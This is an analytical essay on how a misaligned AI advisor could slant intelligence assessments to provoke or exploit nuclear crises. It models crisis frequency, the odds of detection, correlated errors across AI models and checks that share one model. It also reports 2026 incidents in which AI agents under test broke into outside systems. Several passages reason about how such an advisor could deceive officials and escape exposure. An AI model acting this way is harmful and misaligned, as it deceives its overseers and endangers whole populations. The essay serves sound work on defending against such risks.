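The crisis developed quickly because India and Pakistan had a 78-year history of conflict. They had fought several wars and had been in some kind of militarised dispute for about 70 per cent of their existence. India had retaliated for attacks in Kashmir with a ground raid in 2016 and an air strike in 2019, so its leaders had plans to draw on and the public expected them to act. The attack was also real, so an advisor would not have needed to invent anything. Both governments would probably have ended up in a crisis whatever it told them.

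The 1967 war and the Qatar blockade also began within weeks after a false report, but the Soviet search for signs of an attack lasted years.

### Where crises happen

The political scientists Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classify only 63 of them, about 5 per cent, as enduring. A rivalry generally counts as enduring if the two states have at least six militarised disputes over 20 years or more. The United States and the Soviet Union are among the 63, as are India and Pakistan.

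That definition makes the research partly circular, since a group of states chosen for fighting often will have fought often. Other political scientists have used different definitions and counted from 34 to 290 rivalries. William Thompson avoided some of the circularity by identifying rivals by how governments regarded each other. In 2001 he reported that rivals had been on opposite sides in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816, and in 21 of the 23 since 1945.

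Paul Senese and John Vasquez describe wars between neighbours as the result of steps that each raise the risk, starting with a dispute over territory. PoliSciData, a publisher of statistics textbooks, summarises related findings that the most dangerous combination is contested territory, a shared border and an existing rivalry, even after allowing for the type of government and whether either state is a major power. India and Pakistan have all three. The United States and China share no border and have no territorial claims on each other, though they could fight over Taiwan.

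These correlations show where an advisor would find crises that arise without its help. They don't prove that a false report would work better on a rival, because the same grievances may cause both the rivalry and the wars.

### How often a crisis comes along

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) lists 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1946 to 2001, an average of one every 2.8 years. The list is widely used and based mainly on the International Crisis Behavior data. In 14 of the crises, the Soviet Union faced the United States, an American ally or Israel. Four were between India and Pakistan, one between China and the Soviet Union, and one between China and the United States.

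Kroenig's list includes some doubtful cases. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) would remove a 1964 crisis in the Congo because the United States only helped Belgian forces with a rescue and never dealt directly with Soviet forces. The list also includes Able Archer, which probably wasn't a crisis for the Politburo.

At least eight later episodes could join the list:

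- India and Pakistan after the Mumbai attacks of 2008, and again in 2019 and 2025;
- China and India at Doklam in 2017 and in Ladakh in 2020;
- the United States and North Korea in 2017;
- Russia and the NATO powers over Ukraine in 2022;
- China and the United States over Taiwan in 2022.

That makes 28 crises in 81 years, and they were not equally dangerous. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises by whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. It places Doklam, where soldiers faced each other over a road, in the safest category because neither side had much reason to strike first and both could control escalation. The Cuban missile crisis was riskier because events could escape the leaders' control.

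If 20 of the 28 offered a misaligned advisor a real opportunity, a usable crisis has come along about once every four years. Suppose crises arrive at random, at an average interval of *m* years. The chance of at least one within *t* years is then:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

With *m* at four and *t* at two, the chance is about 39 per cent. The answer depends heavily on how choosy the advisor has to be:

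| Average interval between usable crises | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 28% | 49% | 81% |
| 4 years | 22% | 39% | 71% |
| 8 years | 12% | 22% | 46% |
| 20 years | 5% | 10% | 22% |

Real crises come in clusters. Kroenig's list has three between 1998 and 2001 but none between 1985 and 1989. Clustering lowers the chance that a given two-year period contains a crisis, because more of them fall in the same few years. But the list leaves out confrontations in which only one state has nuclear weapons, such as the American war with Iran in 2026. Crises of all kinds are much more common, with 300 between 1963 and 2019.

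### Why waiting would be easier

In the earlier chain, six conditions remained once officials trusted the advisor. At 50 per cent each, their combined chance was 1.6 per cent. If a crisis has already begun for other reasons, the first four hold, and the remaining two are that neither side backs down and that nuclear forces become involved. At 50 per cent each, their combined chance is 25 per cent. Multiplying that by the 39 per cent chance that a crisis arrives within two years gives nearly 10 per cent, about six times the chance of building a crisis from peacetime.

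Waiting also requires far less deception. The advisor can give honest answers until the crisis comes, and every correct one makes officials trust it more. An advisor that creates a crisis has to mislead officials for months while the other state is behaving normally, and each false assessment gives them another chance to notice.

Waiting for a crisis may be easier for the advisor, but it does not necessarily add more danger, because that crisis would have been dangerous anyway. Suppose the advisor's influence raises the chance of each step from 50 to 65 per cent. In an existing crisis, the chance of completing the last two steps rises from 25 to 42 per cent, and the advisor is responsible only for the difference. Multiplying that difference by the 39 per cent chance of a crisis gives about 7 percentage points of added risk over two years. A crisis built from calm would be entirely the advisor's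 doing, and the chance of completing all six steps at 65 per cent each is 7.5 per cent. On these invented numbers, the two routes add about the same risk, if the advisor has time to finish building the crisis. Someone who agrees that a clever advisor would wait can therefore still think that governments should worry about the calm years.

### When waiting fails

An advisor serves particular governments, and their crises may be rare. India has been in nine of the listed crises since 1990, or about one every four years. The United States has been a direct party to four, which gives a 19 per cent chance of another within two years. Britain has been in only one, over Ukraine. The chance of a direct American–Russian crisis as serious as those in Barrett and colleagues' model is about 5 per cent within two years. An advisor that needed a confrontation between Britain and France might wait indefinitely.

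The other obstacle is replacement. Developers bring out new models every few months, and governments may switch suppliers. Suppose that replacement also happens at random, once a year on average. The chance that a crisis comes first is the crisis rate divided by the sum of the two rates:

0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 20%

Replacement is a bigger problem for an advisor trying to build a crisis over three years. Its chance of lasting that long would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, and it would still have to create the crisis. Neither figure applies if the replacement has the same aim, which is possible when a developer trains successive models in similar ways.

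This comparison assumes an advisor that plans. A system with a constant bias towards alarm does not choose between creating a crisis and waiting for one. It would make calm relations slightly worse every week, and it would still be biased when a crisis began for other reasons. So the argument that a rational schemer would wait is no reason to worry less about a biased system.

### The 36 pairs

Nine states have nuclear weapons, so there are 36 possible pairs. Seven are plainly standing rivalries in late 2026. The United States has three, with Russia, China and North Korea. Britain and France each have one with Russia, and India has one each with Pakistan and China. The friendly meetings in Shenzhen may have eased some of these rivalries, but the countries still plan for war with each other.

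That leaves 29 pairs in which neither state seems to expect to settle a dispute by force. About six of these are doubtful, such as Israel and Pakistan, which have no diplomatic relations, or Britain and China, which could be drawn into a war over Taiwan. A cautious count would exclude the doubtful pairs and leave 23 calm ones, still almost two-thirds of the total.

Peaceful relations between countries vary widely. Diehl, Goertz and colleagues devised a scale, described by Our World in Data, with two levels of rivalry and three of peace. The levels of peace, from lowest to highest, are "negative peace", "warm peace" and a "security community", whose members no longer consider war with each other. Israel and Pakistan would be near the bottom of these three levels, and Britain and France at the top. An advisor would probably find it easier to set Israel and Pakistan against each other, but they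 have so little contact that it is hard to see what they would fight over.

None of the 28 crises was between states as friendly as Britain and France. A planner trying to cause a nuclear crisis anywhere would have little reason to start with two states whose relations are calm.

### Enlarging a minor dispute

An advisor could also help turn a small incident that has already happened into a crisis. Such incidents are far more common than crises. As IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* explains, the International Crisis Behavior data leave out everyday hostile speeches, border incidents and provocations. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) presents a separate set of "near crises", which lack just one essential element of the project's definition of a crisis. An alarming assessment might supply that element, for example by convincing leaders that an incident was likely to lead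 to fighting.

Suppose two rivals have four serious incidents a year, and each incident has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a crisis. The chance of at least one crisis in two years is then about 15 per cent. If slanted advice doubled the risk from each incident, that chance would rise to about 28 per cent. The advisor could use incidents that were happening anyway, so it would not have to invent one or wait years for the right one.

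Early reactions seem to matter a great deal. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) examines the first three moves in those 300 crises: the trigger, the response and the counter-response. It suggests that these stages may be the most volatile, because neither side yet knows the other's limits or how the other will interpret its actions. It also finds that states were more likely to respond in kind when the stakes were low. A harsh response to a minor incident is therefore more likely to provoke a harsh reply, and a mild one is more likely to calm things down. The study covers incidents that had already become crises, so its findings may not apply to smaller ones.

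Rivals often do contain such incidents. In April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot, but they settled the matter with a carefully worded letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry". Both knew that the collision had happened and disagreed only about its cause, and an advisor's interpretation could matter in that kind of dispute.

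Friendly states have incidents too. In May 2021 French fishing boats gathered off Jersey to protest about licences, and a French minister had suggested that France could cut off the island's electricity. Britain sent two naval patrol ships and France sent patrol boats. The fishermen went home the same day. An advisor could have described the French boats as threatening, but for that to lead to a nuclear crisis, British leaders would have had to believe that France was prepared to fight a nuclear-armed ally over fishing licences.

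## Who else would notice, and would that stop it?

If an AI advisor told British leaders that France was ready to fight over fishing licences, they could ring their embassy in Paris. They could also learn from analysts, allies and newspapers that the claim was absurd. It will be hard for an advisor to start a crisis while leaders trust these sources more than they trust the advisor. The risk therefore largely depends on whether the sources share its mistakes, and on what happens after one of them finds an error.

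### What each channel could contradict

| Channel | What it could contradict | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival intelligence agencies | The advisor's reading of the evidence | They may use the same AI model |
| Human sources | Claims about another government's plans | Few people know those plans, and a source may lie |
| Satellites and other sensors | Claims about troops, ships, missiles or alerts | They can't photograph an intention |
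| Allies | Claims about a state they also watch | They may be repeating intelligence they were given |
| Diplomats | Claims about another government's mood and politics | Leaders may think foreign officials have fooled them |
| The other government | Almost any false claim about itself | A guilty government would also deny it |
| Journalists and commercial imagery | Visible build-ups and fake public statements | They rarely know what a secret assessment claims |
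| The AI developer | A pattern in how the system behaves | It may have no access to a classified network |

False reports about physical things are the easiest to contradict. If an advisor claimed that another state was massing troops, at least four of these channels could look for the troops. Even outsiders can sometimes detect a military buildup. In 2021, independent researchers found fields of new Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite images.

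Far fewer people could check a false report about another government's intentions. That government knows the truth, but its denial would prove little. The remaining checks are human sources, diplomats, and analysts who read the same evidence differently. Even analysts who are right may not change the decision. In October 2002 the US State Department's intelligence bureau said the evidence did not show that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Most other agencies disagreed, and the United States invaded five months later.

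### How exposure adds up over time

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody exposes the advisor. If that chance never changes, the probability of exposure within *n* months is 1 − 0.95^*n*. This makes a slow plan much riskier for the advisor than a fast one:

| Monthly chance of exposure | Three weeks | 17 months | Two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.7% | 16% | 21% |
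| 5% | 3.5% | 58% | 71% |
| 20% | 14% | 98% | over 99% |

At one a week, an advisor would take seventeen months to deliver the 73 slightly alarming assessments in the earlier example. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure each month, it would be more likely than not to be exposed before it finished.

The calculation may be too optimistic because it assumes a fresh chance of exposure every month. Suppose the slant is equally likely to be a kind that officials have a 10 per cent chance of detecting each month or a kind they can't detect at all. The chance of exposure in the first month is still 5 per cent, but the chance within two years falls from 71 to 46 per cent. A year without exposure would also be less reassuring. If the advisor were slanted and nobody had exposed it after 12 months, the chance that the slant was undetectable would have risen from 50 to 78 per cent.

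### Five checks that may amount to one

The number of channels can mislead in a similar way. If five channels each have a 30 per cent chance of catching an error, and they work independently, all five miss it about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5), so at least one catches it about 83 per cent of the time. If all five rely on the same model and always fail together, they catch it only 30 per cent of the time.

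Adding a sixth check that used the same model would leave the chance of detection at 30 per cent, while adding an independent check with its own 30 per cent chance would raise it to 51 per cent. A government that already has several AI-assisted assessments would therefore gain more from one analyst who works without the shared model than from another assessment that uses it.

Real agencies would fall somewhere between these extremes, and research on language models gives some idea of where. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On another set, which covered more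 models and mostly offered ten options per question, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

Models from the same company made the same errors more often, so buying from different suppliers helps a little. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. Governments that buy the most accurate models may therefore be choosing the ones most likely to share mistakes.

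Using different providers doesn't guarantee different models either. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers can therefore overstate a system's diversity, and that auditors should measure how similarly the models behave.

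A government might also ask one model to check another's work. Kim and colleagues tested this by having the most accurate model from each company mark other models' answers. Each gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Forecasts, votes and a caveat

Intelligence assessments are more like forecasts than exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. As a rough illustration, suppose the five checks all give the same result 78 per cent of the time and are independent otherwise, which produces a correlation of 0.78. Together they would catch an error about 42 per cent of the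 time, which is much closer to the rate for one check than to the rate for five independent checks.

Copies of a single model have the same problem. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model contributed about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6 per cent of the time, while one copy alone was right 70.2 per cent. That difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the other nine copies helped.

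A majority vote among models does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. This gives an intelligence agency a reason to investigate a dissenting assessment instead of outvoting it.

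These correlations may exaggerate how much the models have in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that even unrelated models tend to fail on hard questions, so how much agreement counts as too much depends on how much one would expect from independent models. This is especially hard to judge in forecasting, where two strangers who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would be wrong by the same amount each time. Some events also surprise everybody, including human analysts. A fair test would compare the models' shared errors with those of rival human agencies, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

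All these figures also describe honest mistakes. Fewer models might share a hidden aim, since it could come from an accident in one company's training. Another company's model would then have a good chance of contradicting the slanted assessments, even if the two models made many of the same honest mistakes. Using several suppliers may protect a government better against a misaligned advisor than against a merely pessimistic one.

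### Jones's lemma

Jones's lemma, a rule from the study of military deception, holds that deception becomes harder as the target gets more channels of information, but that a deceiver who controls several of them becomes more convincing. It is named after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked in intelligence during the Second World War. *Games, deception, and Jones' Lemma* models the problem as a game in which one player watches an opponent through a network of sensors and the opponent can try to deceive them.

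An AI advisor is unusual because it belongs to the side that owns the sensors. It might not control any satellite, embassy or foreign agency, but if officials read the reports from all of these through its summaries, it has some influence over every channel. The officials may still believe that the channels are independent.

The effect on a leader's beliefs could be large. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, then reads four summaries from apparently separate sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of an attack. An honest ambassador then reports the opposite, with a ratio of 1/3. If the leader treats all five reports as independent, the combined ratio is 27 and the estimate rises to about 21 per cent. If the leader knows that the four summaries all reflect one AI system's output, they count as one report, the ambassador's report cancels it out, and the estimate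 stays at 1 per cent.

The important factor is therefore how many channels reach the leader without passing through the advisor. A government could have excellent satellites, spies and allies and still have few such channels.

### How long the breaches of 2026 went unnoticed

Several AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026 while their developers were training or testing them. The incidents show how long people can take to notice unauthorised behaviour by an AI, although these agents were not advising governments or trying to start a conflict.

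| Breach | When it happened | When the developer knew | Did the victim notice first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI's agents) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, nine days after it began | Yes, within days |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's agent) | 19 June | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | No |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | 23 to 24 July, about three months or more after the earliest | No |
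| Three companies (Google's model) | May | Late July, about two to three months later | Not reported |

Hugging Face found its intruder by using AI to sort through security data. When it described the attack in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know whose AI was responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling stolen credentials it had found during a separate investigation. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack, and that only then did OpenAI realise both companies were investigating the same incident. Each company had half of the evidence, and they worked out what had happened by sharing it.

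Anthropic began looking for breaches because of OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified all three breaches within two days. The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. Google's breaches happened in tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July. Google did not publicly confirm the breaches until September.

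In Anthropic's case, one discovery led to others. If a government caught its advisor slanting assessments and said so publicly, other governments using the same model could check their own advisors. Those with good records could do this quickly, because most of the delay in Anthropic's case came before anybody looked.

A 5 per cent monthly chance of exposure would mean an average wait of 20 months, much longer than these delays. But the table can't include breaches that nobody has discovered, which biases the comparison. The breaches also left far more evidence than bad advice would.

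### Why slanted advice is harder to find

An intruder has to do things that an ordinary user would not, such as running unauthorised code or taking passwords. Computers log many of these actions, and a security team can decide beforehand which ones should set off an alarm. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from when reconstructing the attack on it. When one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package on a public registry, the registry's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour.

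A slanted assessment breaks no such rule, because the official is only asking an approved system a question and getting an answer. The log may contain the whole exchange, but a reviewer couldn't tell from it that an honest advisor would have described the other state as less threatening.

An auditor has to compare many answers to find a slant. Suppose an honest advisor would call an ambiguous event threatening 50 per cent of the time, and a slanted one 60 per cent of the time. An auditor would need about 150 assessments to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest system. Collecting them at one a week would take nearly three years. The auditor would also need to know the honest rate, and nobody has a reliable figure for it.

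An auditor with a copy of the system could find a simple bias much more quickly than by waiting for new assessments. They could give the system thousands of past cases in a day, or describe the same military exercise many times and change only the name of the country. These tests would work less well if the system recognised them and answered differently, so the auditor would also want to compare its test answers with those the system had given officials in ordinary use.

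Fabrication is easier to catch. If an advisor invents a missile convoy, an analyst can look for the original photograph, much as officials went back to the underlying intelligence about the Chinese ship.

### From noticing to stopping

After someone notices an error, the correction must still arrive before the other side has reacted, reach a person with the power to change course, and convince that person. If each of these steps has a 70 per cent chance of success, given the ones before it, all three succeed 34 per cent of the time. Five independent checks that each have a 30 per cent chance of catching the error would together catch it 83 per cent of the time, but stop it only 29 per cent of the time. If the checks always failed together, they would stop it 10 per cent of the time. Adding more independent checks could not raise the 29 per cent above 34 per cent, but improving each of the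 three later steps from 70 to 90 per cent would raise it to 61 per cent.

OpenAI's experience shows how a warning can fail to reach the right people. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a security test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

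OpenAI acted in between, but addressed too little of the problem. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the company took the affected software offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling incidents did not understand why the message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to communicate and reached the internet again. A government could make a similar mistake by withdrawing one false assessment but continuing to use the advisor that wrote it.

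The Medicare breach shows how slowly a warning can travel even when everyone involved is working in peacetime. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from documents that the Australian government released:

- OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but it did not email the government agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach.
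- The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.
- They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, after a weekend.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

The government ordered an investigation that would also examine why its systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Nine days would be a long time in a crisis like the one in 2025, when India fired missiles at Pakistan 15 days after the attack that started the crisis. Officials would presumably pass on a warning about war faster than one about a statistics website. In the missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, checks reached the relevant commanders within minutes because the procedures existed and the people were already talking to each other. Governments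 have no equally well-tested procedure for telling a leader that months of assessments may have been slanted.

Even a prompt correction may not change what leaders do. In 1967, Field Marshal Amer learned from his own chief of staff within days that the Soviet warning was unfounded, but the Egyptian deployment continued. Qatar's denial in 2017 came within hours but did not change the outcome. By early 2003, UN inspectors had visited hundreds of sites in Iraq without finding stockpiles of banned weapons, but the invasion went ahead. In all three cases, the leaders had other reasons to act, so disproving one claim did not remove their motive.

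A leader with no such motive might still discount the correction. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of an attack, and satellite analysts then report no sign of preparations. If that report is ten times as likely when no attack is coming as when one is, the leader's estimate should fall to 9 per cent. But if the leader thinks the other state is good at hiding its forces, the report might be only twice as likely, and the estimate would fall to 33 per cent, which could still be high enough to justify an alert. An advisor could therefore weaken a correction by emphasising the other state's skill at concealment, without disputing the satellite images.

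A correction is most likely to work if it arrives before the other state puts its own forces on alert, because until then it has to persuade only one government.

### Does calm help?

In peacetime, people have more time to find an error, and waiting carries little risk. A leader who doubts a report can ask for another opinion next week, and nobody has forces in position to exploit the delay. The 17 months in the earlier example are about 40 times as long as the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis. To have the same overall chance of catching an advisor in a crisis that short, people would have to be about 40 times as likely to expose it each day.

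Other people might well be less likely to notice an AI advisor's slanted reporting in peacetime than in a crisis. In a crisis, the best analysts, the satellites and the leader all focus on one subject. In a quiet year, a slightly gloomy paragraph about a friendly country may go into a file without anyone caring enough to dispute it. The breaches of 2026 support this worry. Anthropic left the records of its earliest incident unexamined for about three months, then reviewed them in two days once it had a reason to.

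However, a quiet country attracts attention once a government proposes to act against it. A minister who wanted to send warships towards France would have to explain why to admirals, lawyers and colleagues, many of whom would ask to see the evidence. The advisor would therefore face its closest scrutiny before the other state had anything to react to. But by then the file would contain a year of unchallenged assessments, and a busy reviewer might take their number as proof.

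The extra scrutiny also depends on what people are looking for. Rival states employ many analysts to study each other, but most of these analysts are looking for signs of danger and may welcome a slanted report as one more. Britain probably has far fewer analysts studying the threat from France, but many British officers, officials and business people deal with the French every week and would find a report of war preparations ridiculous. Calm therefore helps most between states with many direct contacts, and much less in a quiet rivalry where each government learns about the other mainly through its intelligence services, especially if those services all use the same AI.
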